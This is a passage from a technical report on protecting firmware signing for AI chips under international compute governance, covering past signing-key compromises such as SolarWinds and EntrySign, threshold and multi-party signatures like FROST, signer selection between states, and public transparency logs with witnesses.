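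The leaks also point to careless storage. Matrosov and Pagani describe private keys stored without encryption or behind easily guessed passwords, and recommend hardware security modules. A module that never releases its key would have kept the MSI intruders from finding the key among the company's files. It would also have kept Clevo from including its key in an update.

### Certificates stolen from NVIDIA

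In February 2022 an extortion group called Lapsus$ broke into NVIDIA. The company said it learned of the intrusion on 23 February. The group claimed to have spent about a week inside the network and copied roughly a terabyte of data. The stolen material included employees' login details, source code, and two certificates with the private keys NVIDIA had used to sign Windows software.

Besides money, Lapsus$ wanted NVIDIA to remove the mining limit from the firmware of its RTX 30 graphics cards, and threatened to publish files about the company's hardware if NVIDIA refused. The group later demanded that NVIDIA also make its graphics drivers open source. NVIDIA did not give in, and the group published some of the files.

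This is the only case in this section in which the intruders openly wanted a restriction lifted, and they tried to force NVIDIA, the signer, to lift it. That suggests they did not have the key for signing the graphics cards' firmware, because they could have used it to release unrestricted firmware themselves. But the evidence is weak, because the group also advertised its own way around the restriction. NVIDIA did not report the loss of a firmware signing key.

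The demand also shows why a signer needs protection from blackmail. An intruder who cannot copy a well-guarded key may still have stolen design work that the company wants back. A single executive might sign one altered firmware image rather than see years of that work published. Requiring approval from people outside the company would make this harder to do in secret.

The two stolen certificates had expired in 2014 and 2018, but Windows still accepted drivers signed with certain old certificates so that older hardware would keep working. Within days of the leak, researchers found malicious programs signed with NVIDIA's certificates. Microsoft told administrators they could use a Windows security policy to control which NVIDIA drivers their computers would load. Rejecting everything signed with the old certificates could have disabled genuine drivers.

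An expiry date protects a device only if the device enforces it. Firmware often stays in use after its certificates expire. Matrosov and Pagani examined certificates for an Intel program that checks some of a computer's most privileged code, and found that 68 percent of those in use had expired. They considered this poor practice but not a vulnerability. A device that rejected expired certificates might refuse to start, and many chips have no reliable clock to check the date.

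Blocking a dangerous file also depends on getting the instruction to every device. In July 2024 Microsoft updated its list of software that Secure Boot should reject, to close a known bypass. The UEFI Forum, the industry group that maintained the common list, did not add the change to that list. According to Matrosov and Pagani, devices that relied on the common list therefore went unprotected against the flaw for about six months, although it was public.

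### Malicious code inserted before signing

In the SolarWinds attack, the company itself signed the intruders' code, so they did not need to steal a key. SolarWinds sold Orion, a program that large organizations used to monitor their networks. Intruders entered the company's systems in 2019 and planted a tool on the computers that compiled Orion. During a build, the tool replaced one source file with an altered version, then put the original back.

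The resulting program contained a backdoor that did not appear in the source code SolarWinds' developers could see. SolarWinds signed the program as part of a normal release and began distributing it in March 2020. To avoid notice, the malicious code waited up to two weeks before contacting the intruders.

SolarWinds told US regulators that fewer than 18,000 customers had installed the affected versions. In February 2021 a White House official said the intruders had made further use of their access at nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. The US government attributed the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR.

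FireEye, a security company that used Orion, uncovered the attack in late 2020. Its staff noticed a second phone registered to an employee's account, and the employee denied owning it. While investigating, the company learned that intruders had stolen its hacking tools. It traced the intrusion to its Orion server, took apart the software, whose signature had been valid throughout, and found the malicious code. It announced the discovery on 13 December.

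The US Justice Department had nearly found the compromise earlier. In May 2020 it noticed unusual traffic from a server running a trial version of Orion and brought in outside investigators, but they did not recognize the cause. Even people investigating suspicious behaviour may not suspect a vendor's signed release at first.

Kaspersky had described a similar technique the year before. While investigating attacks on game companies by the group suspected of carrying out ShadowHammer, it found an altered version of a standard Microsoft tool that combines compiled code into a finished program. The tool inserted malicious code only when building one particular program. Kaspersky could not tell whether a developer had installed the altered tool by mistake or the attackers had put it there after breaking in.

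Several defences that would have helped MSI would have done little for SolarWinds. A hardware security module would still have signed the bad release. Multi-party signing would have failed if every signer had relied on the same build computers. A public log would have recorded the file as an ordinary release, although it would have given investigators a fixed copy to examine.

A stronger defence, called a reproducible build, is to have several organizations compile the same source code on separate computers and compare the results. It works only if the build process always turns the same source into exactly the same file, which takes careful preparation. If SolarWinds had done this, a clean computer would have produced a different file from the company's own, and someone could have stopped the release before signing.

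A governance rule should therefore require inspectors to check the finished firmware as well as its source code. Suppose that inspectors from three countries read a chipmaker's source code and confirm that it contains a compute limit. If an intruder has altered the build, the firmware that reaches the chips may still lack the limit. A test on a real chip would reveal a limit that was missing everywhere, but could miss an exception for particular serial numbers. Comparing independent builds would reveal either change, unless the intruder had altered all the build computers or the source code itself.

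Kaspersky recommended that software companies check a program for malicious code again after signing it. That could catch some attacks of this kind. But scanners look for suspicious patterns, and a missing compute limit might not resemble malware, because removing the limit could mean changing only one number.

### A faulty signature check

In February 2025, Google researchers disclosed a flaw, later called EntrySign, that let them write microcode updates that AMD processors accepted as genuine, even though they did not have AMD's private key. Microcode is the set of low-level instructions that determines how a processor carries out its operations. As a demonstration, the researchers changed the processor's random number instruction so that it always returned 4.

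If files A and B have the same hash, a signature on that hash is valid for both. An attacker could take the signature from AMD's harmless file A and attach it to a malicious file B.

AMD had used a function called AES-CMAC where it needed a secure hash. CMAC is designed to let two parties who share a secret key confirm that nobody else has altered a message. Anyone who knows the key can create different messages that give the same result, so CMAC is not a secure hash once the key is known.

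Matrosov and Pagani recount that the researchers discovered AMD had used a published example key from a NIST document. AMD put the key in its first Zen processors, which went on sale in 2017, and kept it until at least the fourth generation. A random key would have delayed the discovery but not fixed the design, because every processor had to contain the key, and someone who extracted it from one could have attacked the others.

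An attacker needs the highest level of control over the computer's software to use the flaw, and the altered microcode disappears when the machine restarts. These are strong limits for most people, but they matter less in a data centre, where the operator has that level of control and can reinstall the altered microcode after every restart. AMD warned that the flaw could defeat a feature meant to protect cloud customers' data from the company running the server.

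If an AI chip's signature check had a flaw like EntrySign, an operator could write firmware that omits the governance rule and reuse the signature from a genuine release. The chipmaker's key would still be in its hardware module, and the official signing log would show nothing unusual because nobody would have requested a new signature.

Google reported the flaw to AMD in September 2024, and AMD began sending manufacturers a fix in December. The researchers withheld the details until March 2025 to give computer owners time to install it. The fix changed how the processor checks updates. AMD did not have to replace its signing key, because the key had not been stolen. The same kind of fix might not work on an AI chip whose faulty check is in read-only memory.

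The flaw had been in AMD's products for nearly eight years before it became public. Researchers found it by studying the processors, and no known attack had alerted them to it. AMD could have prevented it by using a standard hash function, and an independent review of the checking code would probably have caught the example key. Such a review is easier when the chipmaker publishes the design of its root of trust, as the Caliptra and OpenTitan projects do.

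### Comparing the failures

These attacks succeeded at different points between writing an update and running it. At SolarWinds, the intruders changed the program before the company signed it. The ASUS attackers got signatures on a program the company had never meant to release. MSI, Clevo and NVIDIA lost private keys, while the computer makers in PKfail trusted keys that other people had always held. In AMD's case, the device that checked the signature was faulty. A regulator that asked only how a company stored its key would have learned little about the problems at SolarWinds or AMD.

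How quickly a compromise was discovered depended heavily on whether the attackers wanted attention. MSI and NVIDIA learned of their losses within weeks, partly because extortion groups have to announce what they have stolen. The attackers behind ShadowHammer and SolarWinds wanted to stay hidden and did so for more than half a year. A government that used a signing key to free its own chips from a compute limit would also stay hidden, and no victim like FireEye would have strange activity on its own network to investigate.

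Public cases do not show how often signing arrangements are compromised, because undiscovered compromises cannot be counted. The PKfail survey comes closest to giving a rate, but it measures only one mistake in PC firmware. AI chips have fewer manufacturers, which may be able to spend more on protecting their keys, but those manufacturers would also face more capable attackers if an agreement between states depended on the keys.

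In the table, "time to discovery" runs from the first known misuse, leak or sale of an affected product until somebody recognized the problem. The last column lists the defence most likely to have helped. In most cases, this is an untested judgement.

| Case | What was compromised | Time to discovery | Devices affected | Could the key be replaced? | Defence that would have prevented or revealed it |
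|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShadowHammer, 2018 | ASUS's update servers and two certificates, or a computer that could sign with them | Seven to eight months | Over 57,000 measured by Kaspersky; estimates from 500,000 to over a million | Yes, but at least 3,000 genuine files used the old certificates | Hardware protection for every trusted key; a public log that ASUS compared with its own releases |
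| MSI, 2023 | Private keys among stolen company files | Up to two months; the thieves published them | 57 products for firmware keys; 116 or 166 for Boot Guard keys | Not the Boot Guard keys on existing machines | Keys kept in hardware security modules |
| Clevo, 2025 | Private keys inside a public update package | Unknown | 10 devices identified | Not on existing machines | Hardware security modules; a search for keys before each release |
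| PKfail, 2024 | Test keys left on finished products | Up to 12 years | About 10 percent of 80,000 firmware images | Yes, through a firmware update | A factory check that rejects test keys |
| NVIDIA, 2022 | Two expired certificates for Windows software, with their private keys | About a week, according to the thieves | No public count | NVIDIA already used newer ones, but Windows still accepted the old ones | Hardware security modules; strict enforcement of expiry dates |
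| SolarWinds, 2020 | The computers that compiled the software | Nearly nine months after release | Fewer than 18,000 customers | Yes, although nobody reported its theft | Independent builds compared before signing |
| EntrySign, 2025 | The processor's signature check | About seven and a half years | AMD processors from the first to at least the fourth Zen generation; no public count | The signing key was not stolen; AMD repaired the check | A standard hash function; independent review of the check |

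## Dividing the power to sign among several parties

Anyone holding the keys that leaked from MSI or the certificates stolen from NVIDIA could produce a valid signature alone. Multi-party signing requires several parties to approve an update. Under a k-of-n rule, at least k of the n parties must approve it. If the rule is three of five, a thief has to compromise three parties, and a government that can command only two can't get its update signed.

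A company can let several employees jointly unlock one key, a chip can check several separate signatures, or the holders of key shares can produce one signature together. The choice affects what the chip has to support and which attacks the arrangement stops.

### Several employees unlocking one key

In the simplest arrangement, a company keeps its signing key in a hardware security module and gives smart cards to, say, seven employees. The module signs only after three of them have inserted their cards and entered their passcodes. The chip receives an ordinary signature, so this method works with chips the company has already sold and with any algorithm the module supports.

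This protects the key from one dishonest employee or one stolen password. It does little against a government order, because the company's managers can tell all seven employees to comply. The complete key also exists in the module and usually in backups. An administrator who can change the module's settings may be able to reduce the number of cards required. The company therefore counts as one signer for a governance rule, however many employees take part.

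### Separate signatures that the chip counts

Each party can instead have its own key. The chip then stores all the public keys (or hashes of them) and counts valid signatures. The parties don't have to share equipment or software, and they can sign in different countries on different days. Anyone who has the update can see who approved it. Proving that a party did not sign some other update is much harder. Petrie and Aarne think it would probably take hardware-backed evidence from every device that contains that party's private key.

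The designer has to build the required signature count into the chip. If the boot code checks only one signature, a later stage of firmware could require three, but whoever signs that stage could remove the requirement.

Extra signatures also take up space. In the boot code described in CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, an elliptic-curve signature takes 96 bytes, while one made with ML-DSA, a newer algorithm designed to resist quantum computers, takes 4,627 bytes and needs a 2,592-byte public key. Three ML-DSA signatures with their keys would take about 22 kilobytes. That is tiny compared with an AI chip's main memory, but the small processor that runs the boot code may have little memory of its own.

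### Splitting a secret into shares

With a threshold signature, no single party holds the signing key, but the chip still checks one ordinary signature. The method builds on secret sharing, which Adi Shamir published in 1979.

To divide a secret among five people so that any three can recover it, a dealer picks a random parabola whose height at x = 0 is the secret, and gives each person a different point on the curve, excluding the one at x = 0. Three points determine a parabola, so any three people can combine their points to find the curve and the secret.

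Suppose the secret is 7 and the dealer picks f(x) = 7 + 3x + 2x². All the arithmetic is modulo 31, so each result is the remainder after division by 31. The five holders receive these shares:

| Holder | f(x) before division | Share (modulo 31) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 21 | 21 |
| 3 | 34 | 3 |
| 4 | 51 | 20 |
| 5 | 72 | 10 |

To recover the secret, three holders multiply their shares by weights that depend only on which three take part, then add the results. When holders 1, 2 and 3 take part, holder 1's weight is (2 × 3) / ((2 − 1) × (3 − 1)) = 3. The same formula gives −3 for holder 2 and 1 for holder 3. The sum is 3 × 12 − 3 × 21 + 1 × 3 = −24, which is 7 modulo 31. Holders 2, 3 and 4 would use the weights 6, −8 and 3, and get 126 − 24 + 60 = 162, which is also 7 modulo 31.

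Two holders who pool their points learn nothing about the secret. For each of the 31 possible secrets, exactly one curve of this form passes through both points, and the dealer was equally likely to have picked any of these curves. Real systems replace 31 with a prime number of about 76 digits.

Secret sharing alone is a poor way to sign firmware, though, because whoever adds up the shares ends up with the complete key.

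### The two rounds of FROST

FROST lets parties sign with their shares of a key without ever putting the shares together. Connolly, Komlo and colleagues (2024) specify it in RFC 9591, *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol*. The document comes from the Internet Research Task Force, a research body, and is not a formal standard.

FROST produces Schnorr signatures. A single Schnorr signer with secret key s picks a fresh random number r, called a nonce, and multiplies a fixed elliptic-curve point B by r to get R, a commitment to r that does not reveal it. The signer hashes R, the public key and the message together to get a number c, called the challenge, and computes z = r + c × s. The signature is the pair R and z. The chip checks it by confirming that z × B equals R plus c times the public key.

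The formula for z uses only addition and multiplication, so the shareholders can each compute part of it. A coordinator, who needs no share of the key, collects the parts in two rounds:

1. **Commitment.** Each signer creates two secret nonces, d and e, and sends the coordinator a public commitment to each.
2. **Signing.** The coordinator sends every signer the message and the full list of commitments. From these, each signer computes the joint commitment R, the challenge c and a personal "binding factor", b. The signer then returns d + b × e + c × (weight × share).

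The coordinator adds the partial results to get z. For example, holders 1, 2 and 3 might sign with the shares above, a challenge of 5, and nonce parts (d + b × e) of 4, 9 and 2. Modulo 31, holder 1 returns 4 + 5 × 3 × 12 = 29, holder 2 returns 9 − 5 × 3 × 21 = 4, and holder 3 returns 2 + 5 × 1 × 3 = 17. These add up to 50, or 19 modulo 31. A single signer with the key 7 and the nonce 15 (4 + 9 + 2) would produce the same signature, since 15 + 5 × 7 is also 50, but the three holders can produce it without anybody knowing the key.

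The binding factor ties each partial result to one message and one list of commitments, which blocks a forgery attack that worked on earlier threshold versions of Schnorr. Signers must delete their nonces after use, because reusing one could expose the signer's key share.

One version of FROST produces signatures that pass the check for Ed25519, a widely used signature scheme, so a chip that already accepts Ed25519 would need no changes. But the signature doesn't show which three parties approved the update, so if a regulator wants to know, the parties have to keep separate records.

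A single participant can spoil a signing attempt by returning a bad result or none at all. The coordinator can identify who sent a bad result and try again with a different group, but Connolly and colleagues leave the surrounding system to detect who failed to respond. If any three of five participants can sign, the failure only delays the update, but if all five must sign, it stops the update.

FROST also leaves open how the parties get their shares. A trusted dealer can create the key and divide it, or the parties can generate it together so that nobody ever holds all of it. Joint generation is possible for new chips, but chips already in use are tied to an existing key by a value in their fuses. Their maker would have to divide that key, and nobody could prove that the maker had destroyed every copy of the original. NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell chips also check RSA signatures, which FROST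 cannot produce, so they would need a threshold method for RSA.

### Post-quantum signatures

A large enough quantum computer could break RSA and all elliptic-curve signatures, including those FROST produces. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) notes that NIST plans to disallow its quantum-vulnerable signature standards by 2035, although they could still be used alongside a quantum-resistant one. Designers of long-lived chips are already moving to post-quantum keys, which are harder to divide among several parties.

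ML-DSA resembles Schnorr signing, but some of the candidate signatures it generates would leak information about the key. The signer tests each candidate and starts again if it fails. On average this takes about four or five attempts, depending on the version. A single signer can do this in private, but parties who share the key have to run the tests jointly, without showing each other discarded candidates that could reveal part of the key.

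Hash-based signatures, such as SLH-DSA and LMS, are harder still to divide. They repeatedly apply hash functions, which scramble their input and leave no simple sum like the one FROST relies on. Brandão and Peralta do not expect anyone to find an efficient threshold method for NIST's current hash-based schemes that works for any k and n and requires each party to store only a little data. They can imagine dividing a large stock of one-time keys among the parties in advance.

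NIST is collecting proposals, and by mid-October 2026 research teams had presented 60 previews in three rounds, covering encryption and other tools as well as signatures. At least three of the previews, named Mithril, Quorus and TALUS, are for threshold ML-DSA, and the Mithril and TALUS teams reported patents or pending patents that might apply. Two others, Haystack and TALH, are attempts at hash-based signatures. In January, NIST planned to require complete submissions by 19 October, but it later said it would confirm the deadline only after the last round of talks. It planned to publish its first report on the submissions in about 2027, which may lead only to recommendations for further work.

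Until that work matures, separate signatures are the safer choice for a new chip that needs post-quantum protection. Each party can use ordinary ML-DSA or a hash-based scheme, and the chip only has to repeat a check it can already do.

Some chips require two kinds of signature. Caliptra combines an elliptic-curve signature with either LMS or ML-DSA, and OpenTitan combines an elliptic-curve signature with SLH-DSA. A signer could divide the elliptic-curve key among five parties and leave the hash-based key with one. An attacker would need both keys, so the division would help as long as elliptic curves remain secure. If a quantum computer broke elliptic-curve signatures, the attacker would need only the hash-based key, which a single party holds.

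### How flexHEG would count signatures

FlexHEG, the proposed guarantee processor for AI chips, would use separate signatures. Petrie and Aarne give a short program for the check, which works as follows:

1. Compute the SHA-256 hash of the new firmware.
2. Take the next signature, which comes with the name of the party that supposedly made it.
3. Skip the signature if that party is not on the list of authorized signers, or if the device has already counted a valid signature from it.
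4. Otherwise, check the signature using the party's public key, and count it if it is valid.
5. Accept the firmware as soon as the count reaches k. Reject it if the signatures run out first.

Skipping repeats stops one party from submitting its signature three times. But the program compares names, not keys, so a key that appears on the list under two names counts twice. This could happen by accident, since Binarly found the same debugging key on devices from several manufacturers. Whoever sets up the list should check that every key is different and that a different party holds each one.

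An approved update can also change the list of signers, which is useful when a signer loses its key or goes out of business. But three of the five signers could use that power to remove the other two. A thief who steals three keys needs to use them only once, because the first malicious update can add the thief's own key to the list and let that key alone approve every later update.

In Petrie and Aarne's scheme, a supermajority might have to approve a new version of the whole system, while a smaller majority could change a value, such as a compute threshold, within a fixed range. A designer could also require all five signatures for any change to the list of signers.

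The designer then has to put the list check in read-only memory or require five signatures for any firmware that could alter the check. Otherwise, three signers could approve firmware that ignores the list.

### Unanimous approvers or weighted votes

For agreements between states, Aarne and Petrie favour a small group of approvers, probably major states or blocs, who must all sign each new set of rules. No state then has to accept rules it considers a threat. But a new restriction has to satisfy even the approver most willing to take risks. Adding approvers makes it more likely that one of them is very tolerant of risk, and slows decisions about a technology that changes quickly.

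Smaller states may not want to join an agreement in which they have no say. Aarne and Petrie suggest letting a group of them act as one approver. The group could share its key using a threshold signature, so that the chip would check a single signature from the group while the members decided how many of them had to agree.

The alternative is to require k of n votes for an update, with some states holding more votes than others. A large company might also have enough bargaining power to get a vote. A state could then stop an update alone only if it had enough votes to block it, but a coalition could impose rules on a state that objects. For example, it could slow down a type of chip that only that state uses, perhaps to make it share its technology. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on enough votes to prevent this, which would in effect make them approvers. They add that some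 people might want a majority to have power over a single dominant state, and that governments might accept this if they didn't know which of them would become dominant.

If an update needs k of n votes to pass, a state needs n − k + 1 votes to block it alone, not n − k as Aarne and Petrie state. Under a rule of seven votes out of ten, a state with three votes can't block an update, because the others still have the seven needed to pass it. A state with four votes can, because the others have only six. The error is clearest when approval must be unanimous, because n − k is then zero, and a state with no votes can't block anything. The mistake doesn't affect the rest of their argument, but a negotiator who relied on it would secure one vote too few for a veto.

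Weighted votes also complicate the program on the chip, which counts each signer once. The program could be changed to add up weights, or a state with more votes could hold several keys. If those keys were kept in the same building, a thief could steal several votes in one break-in.

Low thresholds could also let two groups approve conflicting versions of the firmware. If any two of five approvers can sign, the groups might have no member in common. If three must sign, the groups share at least one member, but that member could still secretly sign both versions. Aarne and Petrie worry about this in cases where a few approvers can extend the life of old firmware after all the approvers have agreed to stricter rules. They suggest keeping each approver's key in a device that numbers everything it signs and refuses to sign conflicting versions, but they leave the details to further research.

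### How many signers should be enough

Raising k, the number of signatures required, makes a malicious update less likely and a deadlock more likely. As an invented example, suppose each of five signers has a 5% chance per year of being compromised and a 10% chance of being unavailable when an update is needed. Assume for now that these events are independent.

The chance that exactly i of the five are compromised is C(5, i) × 0.05^i × 0.95^(5 − i), where C(5, i) is the number of ways to choose i signers from five. Under three of five, an attacker needs at least three:

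- exactly three: 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² = 0.113%
- exactly four: 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 = 0.003%
- all five: 0.05⁵ = 0.00003%

The total is about 0.12% a year, compared with 5% for a single signer. A deadlock also requires at least three unavailable signers, since n − k + 1 is three here. The same formula with 10% in place of 5% gives about 0.9%.

Suppose there is also a 2% chance each year that one state gains the power to command all five signers, perhaps because they all do business or store their keys there. If that happens, k makes no difference. In the other 98% of cases, the earlier calculation still applies, so three of five gives a total risk of 2% + 98% × 0.12%, or about 2.1%.

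| Signatures required | Compromise, if signers are independent | Compromise, with a 2% chance that one state commands all five | Deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 23% | 24% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 4.2% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 2.0% | 8% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 2.0% | 41% |

Requiring all five signatures almost eliminates the risk from signers being compromised independently, but leaves them unable to approve an update 41% of the time. If one state might be able to command all the signers, raising the requirement from three signatures to five lowers the risk only from 2.1% to 2.0%, while deadlocks increase just as much.

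Adding signers whom the same state can command helps just as little. Requiring five of nine signatures would reduce the independent risk to about 0.003%, but the total would still be 2.0%. A much more effective approach is to choose signers so that no single state can command enough of them to sign. If the state could command only two signers in a three-of-five scheme, it would still need one more, and the total risk would fall to about 0.4%.

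The example assumes that a signer compromised at any time during the year stays compromised, although a signer who notices a theft can replace its key. It also treats unavailability as random. Governments sometimes refuse to sign to get something in return, and they are most likely to do so when the update matters most.

### Choosing the signers

The vendor is hard to leave out because it writes the firmware, knows the hardware best and will usually have to repair any flaw. But it also sells chips to the people a governance rule restricts, and its home government can give it orders.

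The chip's owner has good reason to stop hostile firmware, and Caliptra's second signature already gives the owner a way to do so. According to CHIPS Alliance, the manufacturer signs to vouch for the firmware, and the owner signs to ensure that only updates the owner has authorized reach the device. Both sign the same header, which contains the firmware's security version and a hash that covers the rest of the package.

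Version 2.1 of the design protects the manufacturer's keys and the owner's keys differently. The boot code compares the manufacturer's keys with a hash in a fuse, while the hash of the owner's keys is in a register, a small memory that other parts of the chip can set. An auditor should find out what sets that register, because the hash in it determines whose signature counts as the owner's.

In OpenTitan's *Secure Boot*, the company that created the chip signs an early stage of the firmware, and the current owner signs the next one. The owner can replace that later stage without asking the creator, and so could remove a governance rule from it. Under Caliptra's arrangement, both parties would have to agree to remove a rule from the jointly signed firmware.

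Requiring both the vendor and the owner to sign firmware protects a governance rule poorly if the owner wants to escape it. The owner will sign firmware that lacks a compute limit, so only the vendor can block it by withholding its signature. The owner could also refuse to sign any update that adds a restriction. Caliptra's arrangement has a different purpose, which is to protect owners from vendors.

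A regulator has more reason to keep the rule in place, and its signature could be required along with the vendor's and the owner's. But it is a much weaker check on its own government. If the vendor and the regulator are both American, an American administration that wanted to exempt a national laboratory might be able to get both of their signatures, and the laboratory, as the owner, would supply the third.

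Rival states have the independence that the calculation requires. The United States and China would be unlikely to agree secretly to free one side's chips from a limit that binds the other's. But each would have a reason to withhold its signature during a dispute. Each would also have to inspect security fixes before the chips received them, and a fix might show an intelligence agency how to attack chips that did not yet have it. The signers could reduce this risk by agreeing on a short review deadline, though a government that needed more time might see the deadline as pressure to approve code it did not understand.

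For a rule that binds several states, a reasonable arrangement is to have the vendor prepare each update and to require signatures from states that don't trust one another. The owner's signature can be added to protect the owner, but it should not count towards the k signatures needed to remove a rule. No single state should be able to command k signers.

### Signers who can't inspect the code

A signer that receives only a hash can't tell whether the firmware still contains a compute limit. Requiring its signature would stop a thief who had stolen only the vendor's key, if the signer confirmed each request with the vendor. It would not stop a bad release that the vendor itself submitted, such as the altered software that SolarWinds signed.

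In the example with five signers, suppose the signers approve whatever the vendor's build produces, and there is a 5% chance each year that someone corrupts that build. The yearly risk when three of the five must sign becomes 5% + 95% × 0.12%, or about 5.1%. Five signers who don't inspect the code are therefore no safer than one signer with a 5% risk.

To add protection, a signer needs the source code, people who can understand it, and its own reproducible build to compare with the firmware it is asked to sign. FROST doesn't do this checking. The coordinator sends the signers the message, and Connolly and colleagues let each application decide which messages its signers should accept.

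States may find firmware easier to inspect than some other parts of the chip. Aarne and Petrie expect firmware and the guarantee processor's logical design to be particularly suitable for checking after someone else has written them, and physical defences against tampering to be much harder to check this way. They also recommend that designers justify each choice to the other parties, which makes it harder to hide a weakness in the design.

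The signers also depend on the device that counts their signatures. If one bloc makes the guarantee processor, the other may suspect that it contains a circuit that accepts a secret signature. Aarne and Petrie suggest giving each device two processors, one from each bloc, and having the device lock down if their results don't match. Countries outside both blocs could also trust the device, unless the blocs colluded. The two processors would still need an enclosure that both blocs trusted. Aarne and Petrie give the example of overhead rising from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost.

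Petrie and Aarne also describe a version with three processors from different manufacturers, in which two can outvote the third. This avoids some shutdowns, since one faulty processor can no longer cause a tie. But they warn that adding processors may make it easier for a single compromised one to sabotage the chip.

### Vetoes and security patches

Requiring unanimous approval protects states from rules they oppose, but it also lets any one of them block a repair. If researchers found a flaw that exposed customers' data on every chip, a government could refuse to sign the patch until the others agreed to relax a compute limit. It could also refuse because it was exploiting the flaw.

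Requiring fewer signatures for security patches would in effect lower the requirement for all firmware, because the chip can't distinguish a patch from any other new code. If three signatures are enough for firmware labelled "urgent repair", three signers can put that label on a version without the compute limit. A lower requirement is much safer for a number in a parameter file, because the chip can check that the number lies within an agreed range.

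A better remedy is to keep the code that enforces the rule small and separate. The vendor could then repair most of the chip's firmware on its own, and the states would have to approve only changes to the guarantee processor's code. This works only if the vendor's code can't switch off the processor's measurements or bypass it. The guarantee processor's code would still have flaws, but a smaller program should have fewer, and the signers could inspect each repair more quickly.

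Aarne and Petrie's arrangement requires every approver to sign new rules but lets a smaller number, such as a majority, extend the life of the current firmware. This prevents one state from shutting down everyone's chips by refusing to sign. If the current firmware has a flaw, though, extending it keeps the flawed version running without a patch.

They also consider the opposite view, that a veto over the whole system might be desirable. If advanced AI could endanger everyone, its development should perhaps continue only while all the major states consent. They think the veto would be more practical if it covered chips used for AI research but not those running services people already depend on. A hospital's chips could then keep working during a dispute over the next training run, but they would still need security patches, which somebody would have to be able to sign without the states'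 unanimous approval.

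## Recording every signed update in a public log

Several signers who agree can still sign an update in secret. Under a three-of-five rule, three governments could approve firmware that exempts their own chips from a compute limit, and the other two might never find out. Update transparency makes this much harder by requiring the signers to record every signed update in an append-only log, which anyone can read and nobody can quietly edit. If chips refuse any update that is missing from the log, the signers can't get them to run new code without leaving a public record.

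The method comes from the web, where browsers rely on companies called certificate authorities to confirm which public key belongs to which website. Intruders have stolen authorities' keys and used them to impersonate well-known sites. Under Certificate Transparency, authorities publish the certificates they issue in public logs, where a website's owner can spot any they didn't request. Google's *Pixel Binary Transparency Technical Details Page* credits the system with greatly reducing the number of wrongly issued certificates.

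### How a hash tree proves what is in the log

A log entry can be just a version number and the hash of a firmware image. The log's operator arranges the entries in a hash tree, or Merkle tree, so a chip can confirm that one entry is in the log without downloading the rest.

Suppose the log has eight entries, A to H. The operator hashes each entry, joins neighbouring hashes in pairs (A with B, C with D and so on) and hashes each pair. Two more rounds of pairing and hashing leave a single hash, called the root. Changing any entry would change the root. The operator signs the root and the number of entries, then publishes the signed statement as a checkpoint.

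To prove that F is in the log, the operator supplies three hashes, called an inclusion proof: one for E, one for G and H together, and one for A to D together. The chip hashes F itself, then combines the result with each of the three hashes in that order. If the final hash matches the root in the checkpoint, F is in the log.

Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof. For a log of 1,048,576 entries (2^20), the proof needs 20 hashes. Google's log for Pixel phones uses 32-byte hashes, and at that size the proof takes 640 bytes. A chipmaker that signed 100 files a day would need almost 29 years to add that many entries.

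A consistency proof shows that the operator has added entries without removing or changing old ones. Suppose the log had six entries yesterday, A to F, and has eight today, A to H. The operator supplies three hashes, one covering A to D, one covering E and F, and one covering G and H. Anyone who kept yesterday's checkpoint can combine the first two to rebuild yesterday's root, and all three to rebuild today's. If both roots match their checkpoints, today's log still contains yesterday's six entries in the same order.

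### Witnesses

A dishonest operator could keep two logs, a public one with only ordinary releases and a second that also contains a secret image. The operator would show the second log only to the chips meant to run that image. Each log would grow properly, so its inclusion and consistency proofs would be valid. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) explains that detecting this takes somebody other than the operator, such as readers who compare the logs they have seen or independent witnesses. The alternative is to keep the log's state in trusted hardware that the operator can't control, but then everyone has to trust the hardware's maker.

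A witness stores the last checkpoint it signed. When the operator presents a new one, the witness requires a consistency proof and adds its own signature only if the proof shows that the new log extends the old one. An honest witness will therefore never sign checkpoints from two conflicting logs.

Suppose a chip requires signatures from seven of ten witnesses. Two conflicting checkpoints would need 14 signatures, so at least four witnesses would have to sign both. The arrangement therefore works as long as no more than three witnesses are dishonest or have lost their keys. In general, a system needs at least 3f + 1 witnesses and 2f + 1 signatures to withstand f bad witnesses.

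With witnesses, an update goes through these steps:

1. The signer signs the firmware image and submits its hash to the log.
2. The operator adds the entry and computes a new root.
3. The witnesses check the new log against the last checkpoint they signed, then sign the new checkpoint.
4. The signer packages the image with its own signature, the inclusion proof and the witnessed checkpoint.
5. The chip checks the whole package before it runs the image.

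Witnesses have a much easier job than the parties in multi-party signing, who approve an update's contents. A witness confirms only that it has seen the entry, so it doesn't need to read the code or agree with the rules. But if four of the ten witnesses are offline or refuse to sign, no update can get through, not even a security repair.

The witnesses' signatures may take up more space than the inclusion proof. Seven separate signatures made with ML-DSA, a quantum-resistant algorithm, would take about 32 kilobytes, roughly fifty times the size of the 640-byte proof.

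### A defence against secretly ordered signatures

Researchers at Yale and the Swiss university EPFL designed witness signatures partly to protect people from secret government orders. In *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning*, Syta, Tamas and colleagues (2015) warned that governments wanting access to personal devices might coerce or bribe software vendors into sending compromised updates to particular users. They also noted that Certificate Transparency, as browsers then used it, could not reliably stop a secret attack, because an attacker who controlled one certificate authority and any two log servers could show a victim a false certificate with false log records.

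The CoSi protocol combines the signatures of thousands of witnesses into a single signature of about 100 bytes. In a test with 8,192 simulated witnesses, signing took just over two seconds on average, even with a 200-millisecond delay for each round trip between witnesses. Collecting separate signatures became impractical beyond about 256 witnesses. A chip governance scheme would probably have far fewer than that, so it could use separate signatures and avoid CoSi's added complexity.

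Bryan Ford, one of CoSi's designers, applied the idea to the FBI's dispute with Apple in 2016. Suppose a government secretly ordered Apple to sign an altered version of iOS 11.2.1. If iPhones required witness signatures, Apple would have to show the altered version to the witnesses, who would notice two different images with the same version number. If Apple changed the version number, the witnesses would still see a signed image that most customers never received. Ford proposed recruiting witnesses in many countries, among them other software companies, civil liberties groups, large customers and governments.

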